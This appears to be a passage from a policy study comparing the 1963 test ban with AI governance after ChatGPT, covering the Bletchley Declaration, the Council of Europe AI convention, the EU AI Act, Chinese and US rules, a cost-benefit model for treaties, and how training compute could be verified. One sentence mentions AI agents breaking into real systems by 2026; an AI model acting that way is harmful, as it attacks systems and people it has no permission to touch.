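Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, gives four reasons for avoiding a treaty. Governments may want to avoid a formal and visible pledge, avoid ratification, stay free to revise or renounce the agreement, or finish quickly. The importance of the subject is not one of the reasons, and he offers the Cuban crisis as proof that informal agreements can settle important matters. Khrushchev removed his missiles in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba and a private one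 to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Kennedy could hardly have kept the second promise secret if he had submitted it to the Senate.

The Cuban crisis produced an informal bargain within days and a treaty the following summer. The 2023 declarations look similar if they are compared with the bargain rather than the treaty, because governments that needed an immediate answer in 1962 also chose not to make it legally binding.

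Lipson doubts that the word "binding" means much between states, because no court will normally enforce a treaty and each party has to protect itself. In his view, governments use treaties to stake their reputations, and breaking a promise does more damage the more public and solemn it was. A government that prefers a declaration can back out with less damage to its reputation. Its partners know this, so they have less reason to rely on the declaration.

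Abbott and colleagues give legal form more weight. Once a rule is law, a state that wants to escape it has to argue from the rule's text, purpose and exceptions, not just from its own interests. They concede that researchers have not yet shown how much difference this makes in practice, especially where delegation is weak, as in the test ban. Their best evidence is indirect. Governments take great care over whether a text binds them, so they presumably think it matters. Soviet and American behaviour fits this. Khrushchev defended resuming nuclear tests in 1961 by saying that nobody had signed anything, an argument he gave up when his government signed the test ban in 1963.

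Informal texts are more attractive when the future is uncertain, because a fixed limit on a changing technology may come to favour a state's rival. According to Lipson, arms control treaties can cope with this problem because weapons take years to build and other countries can watch the work, so each side can estimate what it will lose under a treaty over the next few years. In November 2023 no government could make such an estimate for AI. GPT-4 had come out fifteen weeks after ChatGPT, and even its developers could not predict exactly what the next model would be able to do.

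*The Concept of Legalization*, by Kenneth Abbott, Duncan Snidal and three colleagues, notes that softer arrangements are common where governments dispute the underlying norms and guard their sovereignty. In a companion article, Abbott and Snidal argued that vague wording is usually deliberate and that softer arrangements may suit parties with diverse interests better than hard ones. A group of twenty-eight countries that included the United States, China and Saudi Arabia was an obvious case for a soft arrangement.

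Britain wanted a text by the autumn that every guest would support. It chose a declaration, which could meet both conditions but had no legal force, so the speed of the 2023 text and its non-binding status were largely the result of one choice. This weakens the comparison between the 336 days to Bletchley and the 281 days to the signing of the test ban, which was a binding treaty.

The hotline agreement shows that governments can conclude a binding agreement quickly if it requires very little of them. It bound the United States and the Soviet Union on the day they signed it, because neither needed to ratify it. It had only two parties, cost them little and limited none of their weapons. In principle, ministers at Bletchley could have signed a similar agreement, such as one to notify one another of serious AI accidents. But even that modest duty would have required 28 countries to agree on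 what counts as an accident.

### A treaty already under negotiation

Governments were negotiating a binding AI treaty in Strasbourg throughout 2023. The talks took place at the Council of Europe, a 46-member organisation that is separate from the European Union and best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. The Council set up its first committee on AI in 2019. While that committee was at work, the Council's parliamentary assembly, PACE, called for a legally binding instrument that would be open to non-members, cover the whole life of an AI system, address "all stakeholders" and include ways to make sure states carried it out. A second committee took over in 2022 with a mandate to negotiate, several months before ChatGPT's release.

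Council of Europe (2023) is the draft AI treaty as it stood after its second reading. It was published on 18 December, twelve days after the G7 leaders endorsed the full Hiroshima framework, and every provision was still subject to governments' reservations. The G7 governments preferred a voluntary code within the G7, but all seven also took part in the treaty talks, with the United States, Canada and Japan joining as non-members of the Council of Europe.

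The treaty dealt instead with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, on which the participants already shared a good deal of law. It did not single out frontier models, and China did not take part.

The committee completed its text in March 2024. Official letters collected by PACE (2024) show that it sent the draft and an explanatory report to the assembly that month. Ministers adopted the convention on 17 May, the date FFF Legal's *Convention On Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy And The Rule Of Law* (2025) gives for the final text. That was 534 days after ChatGPT's release, nearly twice the time from the end of the Cuban crisis to the signing of the test ban, even though the negotiators had started work before the release.

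The convention requires each party to take measures to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It sets out principles such as transparency, accountability, equality and privacy. People whose rights an AI system has seriously affected must have remedies, and governments must assess risks and consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. A party may adjust its measures to the severity and likelihood of harm. It reports to the conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that.

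Three exemptions narrow it considerably:

- Matters of national defence fall outside the convention altogether.
- A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, provided these respect international law.
- It does not cover research and development on systems that nobody can yet use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

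The third exemption excludes much of what governments discussed at Bletchley, where the main practical idea was to test frontier models before release. In most cases, the convention would not cover a company that trains a dangerous model and keeps it inside its own laboratory.

The convention also covers private companies only partly. The parliamentary assembly had asked for a treaty addressed to all stakeholders, but the convention applies fully only to public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For other private actors, each government must "address" the risks but may choose how, and must declare its choice. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, includes three such declarations. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations directly to private actors, Ukraine will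 take "other appropriate measures", and the EU will rely mainly on its AI Act.

### Signed, but not in force

Nine states, including the United States, Britain and Israel, signed the convention along with the EU when it opened for signature on 5 September 2024. A year later, 16 countries and the EU had signed (Wahl, 2025, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). Bosnia and Herzegovina, Armenia, North Macedonia and Albania have since signed, bringing the number of countries to 20.

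The convention is not in force, although some websites report that it is. Five signatories must ratify it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. Overheid.nl lists one ratification and no date of entry into force. That ratification is the EU's, which Council of Europe (2026) announced on 15 May 2026, during a meeting of ministers in Moldova. Because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, four more signatories must ratify, including at least three Council of Europe members, such as Britain, Norway or Switzerland.

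The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law". Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, summarised his argument in September 2026. The convention has the form of hard law because it is a treaty, but so far it works mainly as a signal. A government that signs can present itself as a supporter of the first binding AI treaty without having to change anything at home immediately, because the text is so broad. Jimoh still thinks signing matters, because signing alone obliges a government not to defeat the treaty's purpose.

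He attributes the slow ratification partly to procedure, such as parliamentary votes, consultation between ministries and the preparation of new laws, and partly to politics. Once the convention is in force, the conference of the parties will begin to interpret it and follow how governments apply it. The conference will have no power to impose penalties, but over time its expectations could narrow what governments feel free to do. Governments may also hesitate to ratify if their competitors stay outside. The EU could move first because its detailed legislation already met most of the requirements.

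The signatures and ratifications fit Jimoh's account, but they would look much the same if governments were merely slow. Like the AI convention, the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention needed five ratifications, three of them from members. It opened for signature in November 2001 and entered into force 31 months later, in July 2004. The Council's 1981 data protection convention took more than four years. By October 2026 the AI convention had been open for 25 months, which is slow compared with the test ban's 66 days from signature to force but normal for the Council of Europe. Jimoh's argument will be much stronger if the AI convention is still not in force in 2028.

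Even in force, the convention would probably rank below the test ban on the scale. Abbott and colleagues place another Council of Europe treaty, the framework convention on national minorities, in the group that scores high on obligation but low on precision and delegation. The same group includes the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which mostly urged action and required little. Two years later, governments added the Montreal Protocol, which set exact limits on the chemicals that destroy ozone. A vague treaty can therefore be a first step, but it can also stay as it is. According to Abbott and colleagues, the rules on whaling kept roughly the same legal form for decades.

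### Binding rules inside countries

No binding rules in international law followed ChatGPT's release, but within a year both China and the United States had imposed legal duties on AI developers, and the EU was close to doing so.

China acted first. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023 and issued the final version in July with six other government bodies. The rules took effect on 15 August, 258 days after ChatGPT's release and 78 days before the Bletchley meeting. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must use lawfully obtained training data, protect personal information, label generated images and video, and keep out content the government prohibits. A service that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment, and its provider must register its algorithm with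 the authorities.

The April draft had been stricter, requiring generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer of language models could have promised. The final version requires only effective measures to improve accuracy, and it does not cover research and products not offered to the public. Several of its remaining terms, such as the duty to uphold "core socialist values", are very vague. But a regulator with wide powers decides what they mean, so Chinese companies do not gain the freedom that governments have under the vague terms of the Bletchley Declaration.

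President Biden signed the American executive order on 30 October 2023, the day the G7 leaders welcomed their code. Most of it instructed federal agencies to write guidance, study risks and hire staff. An executive order cannot by itself regulate private companies, so Biden based the most important duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Companies had to tell the government when they were training very powerful models, how they protected the model weights and what their safety tests had found. Until the Commerce Department set its own threshold, the duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, probably more than any company had used by then. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

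President Biden's executive order turned part of the voluntary promises made in July 2023 into law within about fourteen weeks, at least for future models. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. He did not need the consent of Congress or any foreign government. Under the test ban, a president who wanted to resume atmospheric tests would have had to give every other party three months' notice.

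The EU's AI Act has been more durable. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021 to regulate uses of AI according to their risk. It would ban a few practices, set strict requirements for systems used in areas such as hiring or policing, and leave most other systems alone. The proposal had almost no provisions for models without a single intended use, such as the one underlying ChatGPT.

Member governments had been discussing "general purpose AI" since late 2021, so ChatGPT only partly explains why the Act covers such models. On 18 November 2022, twelve days before OpenAI released the chatbot, their ambassadors approved a text with a section on the subject that left most of the detail to later decisions by the Commission. After the release, the subject moved to the centre of the negotiations. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for direct duties on the developers of what it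 called foundation models. In November, shortly after supporting the Hiroshima code and the Bletchley Declaration, France, Germany and Italy argued that codes of conduct would be enough for such models. They gave way, and negotiators agreed on binding rules in December.

Under the final Act, developers of general-purpose models must document them, inform companies that build on them, respect copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose "systemic risk", and their developers must also test for and reduce dangers, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. These duties resemble several headings of the Hiroshima code, but the Commission can enforce them with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the duties for general-purpose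 models began to apply a year later. *Regulating AI from Europe* (Presno Linera and Meuwese, 2025) treats the Act and the Council of Europe convention as twin instruments, finalised at almost the same time.

Whether the AI Act counts as domestic or international law depends on the definition. It applies inside the EU, and no other power has to obey it at home. But the EU has 27 member states, and Abbott and colleagues cite European Community law as an example of hard international law, with high scores on all three measures. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) also calls the Act the first international legally binding regulation of AI. On that view, 27 countries accepted binding international rules on advanced AI about twenty months after ChatGPT's release.

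The exception is limited, because these countries had long ago agreed by treaty that the EU could make law for them, and the Act needed no new ratification. The Act also doesn't restrain any rival government, whereas the test ban mattered because the United States and the Soviet Union each limited the other. Natorski finds that when states deal with AI outside such a union, they bring companies and other groups into the discussion but keep the final decisions themselves, and their commitments are soft law.

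### What the shocks changed

Most of the binding texts had a predecessor that was older than the shock.

| Binding text | What existed before the shock | What changed afterwards | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Western draft of August 1962 | The Soviet Union dropped its condition on underground tests | In force since October 1963 |
| EU AI Act | Proposal of 2021 and a thin section on general-purpose AI | Direct duties for the developers of such models | In force since August 2024 |
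| China's generative AI rules | Rules on recommendation algorithms and on synthetic images, sound and text | A new text for generative services | In force since August 2023 |
| Council of Europe convention | Committee work since 2019 and a first draft | Little that is specific to chatbots or frontier models | Not in force |
| US executive order | A power to demand information, never used for AI models | Reports on training and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |

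China's generative AI rules, like the European ones, built partly on work that predated ChatGPT. China issued rules on "deep synthesis" (artificially generated or altered media) on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release. The generative AI rules of summer 2023 refer to them for labelling and use the same algorithm registry. Chinese officials could write the new text in a few months because they already had its main instruments.

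These cases support the idea that a shock mainly alters texts already in progress, but such support is easy to find, because almost every law has some predecessor and a historian who looks for one will usually find it. Comparing the draft before the event with the text afterwards is more informative. That comparison shows a large effect on the EU's AI Act, where a marginal subject became one of the last and hardest to settle. The effect on the Council of Europe's convention was much smaller. Its negotiators did not turn it into a treaty on frontier AI, and ChatGPT did not hurry them either, since they finished four months after the November 2023 deadline in their mandate.

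The difference may lie in who could reopen the text. The European Parliament had not yet taken its position when ChatGPT appeared, so a majority of its members could add what they wanted. The governments negotiating in Strasbourg needed consensus, so broadening the treaty would have meant persuading all of them again.

The American order fits the pattern worst. Its reporting duty had no earlier draft, and Biden could impose it because an old law let him act alone. It was also the only one of these rules to disappear. That may be more because it was part of an executive order than because it had no earlier draft, since a president could have revoked an order that had taken ten years to prepare just as quickly.

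## What governments feared and what a binding limit would have cost them

In 2023 China, the United States and the EU all worked on domestic legal duties for AI developers, but none offered to limit its own AI if a rival did the same. Domestic rules are easier to accept because a government can change its own rules, whereas a mutual limit is harder to escape and much of its value depends on whether the other side complies.

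### A condition for accepting a limit

A simple condition describes the choice. A government accepts a mutual limit if:

*fall in the chance of disaster × size of the disaster > benefit given up + chance of being cheated × damage from being cheated*

- The **fall in the chance of disaster** is how much less likely the limit makes it. A government may be terrified of a disaster and still gain nothing from a limit that would not prevent it.
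- The **size of the disaster** is how much harm it would do, in that government's eyes.
- The **benefit given up** is what a government loses by complying while its rival complies too. It can include weapons, sales, a technical lead and any secrets that inspectors would learn.
- The **chance of being cheated** is the chance that the rival breaks the limit and escapes detection for long enough to gain from it.
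- The **damage from being cheated** is the harm the rival could then do.

No government can measure all of these precisely in the same units, but the condition helps to show which disagreements matter. It has to hold separately for every state whose participation is necessary, by that state's own estimates.

The political scientist Robert Jervis reasoned similarly in his 1978 article *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*. He used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by cheating, but both do badly if both cheat. Jervis concluded that states are more likely to cooperate when mutual cooperation benefits them greatly, failure to cooperate does both sides serious harm, and a state loses little if it cooperates while the other cheats.

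A shock can raise a leader's estimate of the danger and also change how much risk the leader will accept. *Fear and Learning in Tehran* (Cohen 2015) cites psychological experiments in which frightened people took fewer risks if they thought they had some control over what frightened them. Cohen argues that leaders learn caution from expecting nuclear war within hours or days, and that knowing about the danger is not enough. Khrushchev said in December 1962 that "it would have been insane not to have been scared". Cohen counts Khrushchev's later concessions in the test ban talks among the effects of that fear.

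The concessions are weak evidence, since Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections before the treaty existed, and Cohen admits that fear is hard to measure. But the same event had at least frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev, and each knew that it had frightened the other. No head of government had a comparable experience with AI in 2023.

### Two worked examples

The numbers in this table are illustrative. They describe the American government's decisions on the partial test ban in 1963 and on a hypothetical treaty in 2023 that would ban training models more powerful than GPT-4. The disaster counts as 10,000 units in both years.

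| | 1963: partial test ban | 2023: cap on AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the chance of disaster | 1 percentage point | 0.2 percentage points |
| Size of the disaster | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| **Expected gain** | **100** | **20** |
| Benefit given up | 20 | 100 |
| Chance of being cheated | 20% | 30% |
| Damage from being cheated | 50 | 100 |
| **Expected cost** | **20 + 10 = 30** | **100 + 30 = 130** |
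| Accept the limit? | Yes | No |

The 1963 result would hold even if the Soviet Union were certain to cheat, because the expected loss would rise only to 70, still below the gain of 100. Changing just one of the other estimates would reverse the result only if the fall in the chance of war were below 0.3 percentage points or the benefit given up were above 90.

In the 2023 example, the government should refuse the cap even if it could detect all cheating, because it would give up a benefit of 100 for a gain of 20. It should also refuse a cap that required no sacrifice, because the risk of being cheated would still be a loss of 30. A higher estimate of the danger could by itself change the answer. The figure of 0.2 points is based on the assumptions that the chance of disaster is about 0.4 per cent and that the cap would halve it. If the chance were 3 per cent, halving it would be worth 150,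 and the government should accept. If the cap removed only a tenth of that 3 per cent, the gain would be 30, and the government should still refuse.

The size of the disaster matters just as much. Someone who takes human extinction literally could reasonably assume a disaster ten times larger, which would raise the 2023 gain to 200. If the disaster is large enough, almost any limit that helps at all is worth accepting. Governments did not reason this way in 2023. They may have discounted distant harms or doubted that any available limit would reduce the danger.

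### What the nuclear powers gave up

In 1963 there was no serious dispute about how destructive a nuclear war would be. *The Danger of False Peril* (Stigler, 2016) cites estimates that a nuclear exchange between the superpowers could have killed more than 200 million people. Kennedy said in his *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963) that both sides had enough nuclear power to destroy the human race several times over.

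It was much less obvious that a test ban would make war less likely. In the June speech, reproduced by the Carnegie Endowment (2003), Kennedy said that a treaty outlawing nuclear tests "would decrease the prospects of war". In August he was more careful about the partial ban, writing in his *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963) that it would not end the threat of nuclear war but could help to ease it by reducing tensions and opening the way to further agreements. Since that effect was indirect, the illustrative one percentage point may be too high.

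The test ban treaty was acceptable to both governments because it restricted their weapons programmes so little. Kennedy told the Senate that it "does not halt American nuclear progress", since the United States had more experience of underground testing than any other country and would continue. According to *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions*, the Soviet government had also become convinced that its programme could go on underground. The treaty restricted the programmes even less than expected. According to a critical essay in The New York Review of Books, the total volume of testing went up, and scientists learned to do almost everything underground that they had once thought possible only in the atmosphere.

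American officers had feared that a ban would do more harm to national defence. The day after the Moscow talks opened, the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent their assessment to the defence secretary, Robert McNamara. It was published as the Office of the Historian's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963). The Chiefs listed what the United States could no longer test properly under a partial ban, including very large bombs, missile defences and the effect of nuclear explosions on its own missile silos. They thought that the Soviet Union already knew more about several of these subjects and might add to its lead by cheating. They concluded that a partial ban would be "militarily disadvantageous", so only "overriding nonmilitary considerations" could justify it.

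The Joint Chiefs were, in effect, estimating the losses and leaving the politicians to estimate the gain. If they had put the benefit given up at 60, the chance of being cheated at 50 per cent and the damage from cheating at 100, the expected loss would have been 110, slightly more than the illustrative gain.

Kennedy disagreed with them mainly about the damage from cheating. He told the Senate that neither underground tests nor undetected illegal ones could enable another power to overcome the American ability to retaliate. McNamara made a similar case in testimony summarised in Real Time 1960s' *Highlights of Secretary McNamara's Senate Testimony Today*. He called American nuclear forces "manifestly superior", with warheads in the tens of thousands. But NZPA-Reuter's *S.A.C. Head Against Test-Ban Treaty* reported that General Thomas Power, who commanded the American bomber force, doubted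 that the country could or would keep its superiority under the treaty.

### What experts disagreed about in 2023

A minister who asked the three leading authorities on AI whether it threatened humanity would have received conflicting advice. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for work that underlies modern AI. In May 2023 Hinton and Bengio signed the statement on extinction. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the idea that AI would threaten humanity "preposterously ridiculous".

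In July 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute published the results of a tournament, held before ChatGPT's release, that measured the disagreement. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent. The median "superforecaster", a person with an unusually good record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38 per cent. The two groups had exchanged arguments for months without coming much closer. Their estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold in the worked example, assuming the cap would halve the risk.

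Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley meeting. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. Most respondents also thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. The estimates of catastrophe are large enough to matter, but they are guesses about systems that nobody had built, and the effect of the wording suggests that many respondents were unsure of their answers.

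Experts also disagreed about remedies, which matters more for the condition. Some wanted a pause, and Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed licences for the most capable models. LeCun argued for open development, in which companies publish their models for anyone to use. Critics of a pause thought it would leave careless developers in the lead. Even a government that believed there was a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe could not know whether a particular limit would reduce that chance, increase it or leave it unchanged.

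A comparison of AI with early nuclear technology, reprinted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, describes the accident risks of AI as "more subtle, theory dependent, or fantastic seeming" than the effects of an atomic bomb on a city, which people could see. That was a fair description at the time of the Bletchley summit, but it fits less well in 2026, after AI agents broke into real systems.

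### What a limit on AI would have cost

Atmospheric tests had almost no commercial value, whereas AI models were the basis of products that people already used and investors expected to be very profitable. On 30 May 2023, the day the statement on extinction appeared, the market value of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, briefly passed a trillion dollars. Two weeks later the consulting firm McKinsey estimated that generative AI could add between $2.6 trillion and $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy. McKinsey sells advice on adopting new technology, so its estimate deserves some suspicion, but governments did base plans on such hopes.

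*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes how states may want to end a costly competition over a military technology without losing its valuable civilian uses. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which had no civilian use, but not aircraft, because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers (Coe and Vaynman, 2019, *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*). Civilian and military uses are even harder to separate in a general-purpose AI model, since the same model may help a chemist design a drug or a poison.

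Still, the cap in the worked example would have left ChatGPT available and stopped only models that did not yet exist. Its immediate effect would have been to restrict the few companies able to build such models, most of them American. The United States would have given up part of its lead, and China would have given up its chance of catching up. Most of the other countries at Bletchley had no company near the frontier, so they would have lost little directly. But they could not reduce the danger much by themselves, since a treaty among Kenya, Chile and Switzerland, for example, would not have limited any frontier model.

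A government also could not tell when it would have enough AI. Once a nuclear power can retaliate after any attack, more warheads add little, which helps explain why Kennedy could be relaxed about Soviet cheating. The comparison reprinted by AI Safety Fundamentals notes that AI has no obvious plateau of this kind. ChinaTalk, commenting on the 2024 US-China talks on AI in Geneva, called it "absurd" to expect either side to restrain its domestic development before an obvious plateau. That is too strong as a general rule, because a government might stop early if it thought the next step was dangerous enough, but neither Washington nor Beijing appeared to think so in 2023.

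### Rivalry between the United States and China

The United States had been trying to widen its lead since before ChatGPT's release. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said that in technologies such as advanced chips the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". On 7 October the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them.

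The 2022 rule covered chips that were very fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded by making versions for China with slower connections, which fell outside the rule. On 17 October 2023, fifteen days before the Bletchley Declaration, the department closed this gap. It replaced the test of connection speed with tests of a chip's total processing power and its processing power per unit of area. It also required licences for exports to many other countries, to keep the chips from reaching China indirectly.

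The next day Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative. It called for international cooperation on AI safety and opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development of AI, a fairly plain reference to American policy.

The controls gave the United States a way to slow China without slowing itself, so it had less reason to accept limits in exchange for Chinese restraint. They also gave China reason to distrust any proposed cap. Chinese officials might have seen a limit at the level of GPT-4, which no Chinese company had then clearly matched, as an attempt to make the American lead permanent.

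France and China had likewise refused the test ban in 1963 because they were behind and still needed to test. The treaty could work without them for a time, since the United States and the Soviet Union carried out most of the tests. By 2023 China was the second power in AI, and Washington would not have accepted a limit that left China out. The United States and the Soviet Union also found it easier to stop together because neither was behind in everything. The Joint Chiefs thought the Americans had an initial advantage in underground testing and the Soviets led in very large bombs.

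The United States and China managed some cooperation on AI in 2023 despite their rivalry. China supported the Bletchley Declaration two weeks after the new chip rule, and on 15 November Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI. Analysts in War on the Rocks find that arms control has been possible in both tense and calmer periods. The Soviet Union and the United States were far more hostile in 1963 than the United States and China were sixty years later, so hostility explains little of why a binding limit was reached in 1963 but not in 2023. How much each side stood to lose by stopping mattered more.

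### What the companies wanted

In 1963 the people with most to lose from a test ban worked largely in government laboratories or under government contracts. Kennedy could compensate them, and he promised the Senate an active programme of underground tests. In 2023 private companies owned the leading AI laboratories. No president could order them to stop without legal authority, and governments depended on them for information about their products.

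Those companies had mixed positions on regulation. Altman asked American senators for a licensing agency on 16 May 2023. Eight days later he said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the EU's AI Act, but he soon withdrew the threat. In June, *Time* magazine published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials in 2022 not to treat its general-purpose systems as high-risk. OpenAI may sincerely have wanted rules for dangerous future models while resisting rules that would have cost it money immediately.

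Other people in the industry distrusted the warnings. Andrew Ng, who had helped found Google's main AI research team, said in October 2023 that large companies were encouraging fear of extinction to obtain regulations that would burden smaller competitors. But his explanation does not fit two of the most prominent people who gave the warnings, because Hinton had left Google before he began warning publicly and Bengio worked at a university.

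The influence that Khanal and colleagues attribute to large technology companies was visible in July 2023, when companies accepted much of what later appeared in the Hiroshima code. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) hold governments partly responsible, describing their role as "complicity". Britain already saw the industry as valuable, and welcomed new company offices in its press release about the safety summit.

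Company influence helps explain why the declarations were mild, but it could not prevent all binding rules. The French company Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha, supported by their governments, lobbied against strict duties for general-purpose models in the autumn of 2023, and the EU adopted such duties anyway. In an international negotiation, companies needed to persuade fewer people, because either the United States or China could have blocked a binding agreement by refusing it.

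### Public support and talk of extinction

If governments follow voters, it is hard to explain the lack of a binding limit on AI in 2023 by weak fear, because polls showed widespread concern among Americans. In April, the polling company YouGov found that 69 per cent supported a six-month pause in some kinds of AI development. In May, 61 per cent told Reuters and Ipsos that AI could threaten civilisation. By August, according to the Pew Research Center, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, up from 38 per cent the previous December. Public Citizen, which campaigns for stricter rules, later said years of polling showed "overwhelming voter support" for a crackdown.

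These figures are close to the 73 per cent of Americans who gave the test ban cautious support in the Harris poll of July 1963, which suggests that the two cases differed for reasons other than majority approval. YouGov also asked people whether they supported a pause without mentioning a possible drawback, such as a Chinese lead, and people can favour a pause without letting it affect how they vote. By 1963 campaigners had spent years turning worry about fallout into marches, petitions and pressure on senators, while the movement for an AI pause was only a few months old.

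A mutual limit would also have needed support in Beijing. In an Ipsos survey from late 2021, 78 per cent of Chinese respondents thought that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 35 per cent of Americans. The Chinese sample was more urban and better educated than the country's population, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

Some leaders spoke of extinction. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the May statement in her annual address to the European Parliament in September 2023. Sunak repeated its central claim on 26 October, six days before the Bletchley meeting. But he added that extinction was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now" and that some experts thought it would never happen. He said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", since it was hard to write sensible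 laws for something people did not yet fully understand.

Kamala Harris, the American vice-president, spoke in London on the first day of the summit and applied the word "existential" to harm suffered by individuals. She asked whether it was existential for an old man to lose his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm. Both speeches suggest that the leaders took extreme risks seriously enough to mention them, but not enough to give up much to prevent them. The speeches are imperfect evidence, because a leader who has already decided against a burdensome limit has a motive to sound calm.

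### Separating fear, cost and rivalry

The worked examples show why comparing 1963 with 2023 cannot by itself identify the main reason there was no treaty in 2023. If the government of 2023 had expected a treaty to reduce the chance of disaster as much as the government of 1963 did, its gain would have been 100 against a cost of 130, and it would still have refused. It would also have refused if it had faced the low costs of 1963 but kept its own weaker expectations, with a gain of 20 against a cost of 30. On these numbers, weak fear and high cost were each enough to prevent a treaty. The examples include rivalry only through its effects, which are to make a lost lead and cheating more harmful.

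Comparisons within the nuclear case are more useful. In the months after the Cuban crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev considered both a complete test ban and a partial one. They failed to agree on the complete ban, which would have ended underground testing and opened Soviet territory to inspectors. They agreed to the partial ban, which did neither and which the Joint Chiefs disliked less. Their fear was the same for both proposals, so what each ban required them to give up must explain much of the difference in outcome.

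The original American plan for international control of atomic energy, proposed in 1946, would have had a United Nations authority own every uranium mine and run the plants that made nuclear fuel. According to the history reprinted by AI Safety Fundamentals, the plan gained support because many people expected atomic weapons to wipe out cities in the next major war. An atomic bomb had destroyed Hiroshima only a year earlier. The plan failed, partly because the Soviet Union would have had to accept outside control before it had a bomb of its own.

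There is less evidence that fear was an independent cause. The United States and Britain had offered the partial ban in August 1962, so for them the condition already held before the Cuban crisis. Khrushchev changed his position after the crisis, but his quarrel with China had deepened in the same months. A treaty that embarrassed China was useful to him even if it did nothing to prevent war. The condition can include such side benefits only by subtracting them from the cost, which makes it easier to satisfy and harder to test.

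The best-supported explanation for the absence of a binding AI limit in 2023 therefore seems to be that governments had too much to lose by accepting one, in large part because of the rivalry between the United States and China. Weak fear probably contributed, and disagreement among experts gave governments a respectable reason for it. Its separate effect is unknown because nobody at Bletchley asked governments to accept a binding duty that required little of them, such as notifying one another of serious AI accidents. If the United States and China had refused even that, weak fear or distrust would be a much better explanation than what they stood to lose.

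## What a binding AI agreement would have had to limit and how it could be checked

Governments that want a mutual limit also need a specific act to forbid, a draft that describes it and a way to check on one another. The nuclear powers had all three in 1963. They could forbid nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, they had a Western draft from 1962, and their instruments could detect atmospheric tests from abroad. American aircraft had detected the first Soviet test in 1949 by collecting radioactive dust over the Pacific.

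Drafting an AI treaty in 2023 would have been harder than drafting the test ban. A nuclear test happens at one moment in one place and leaves debris. Training a large model takes weeks or months, and the building looks much the same from outside whether its computers are training a new model or running an old one for customers.

### Four acts that a treaty could have limited

The table sets four candidates beside the act that the test ban forbids.

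| Act | How exact the limit is | Who could have checked it in 2023 | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion in the air, in space or under water | Very exact | Any state with the right instruments, from outside | Hardly at all |
| Training above a set number of operations | Exact, once states agree how to count | The developer and the owner of the computers; foreign governments only through inspectors or spies | Badly, because the same ability needs fewer operations each year |
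| Training a system more powerful than GPT-4 | Vague without agreed tests | Testers with access to the model, after training | The line stays put, but more developers can reach it |
| Releasing a model without testing it | Exact about release, vague about testing | Anyone can see a release, but few can judge the tests | The tests need constant revision |
| Using AI for a particular purpose, such as launching nuclear weapons | Can be exact | Almost nobody outside the government concerned | Well |

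### How to count computing

A computing threshold is measured in floating-point operations, single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A developer can estimate the total from the model's design. For an ordinary language model, it is about six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens (word fragments) the model reads in training. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion weights and read 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10^23 operations.

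An inspector who cannot see the model can estimate the computation used to train it by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second at the low precision that some developers use for training, though in practice it might reach half that speed. At that rate, sixteen chips would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24.

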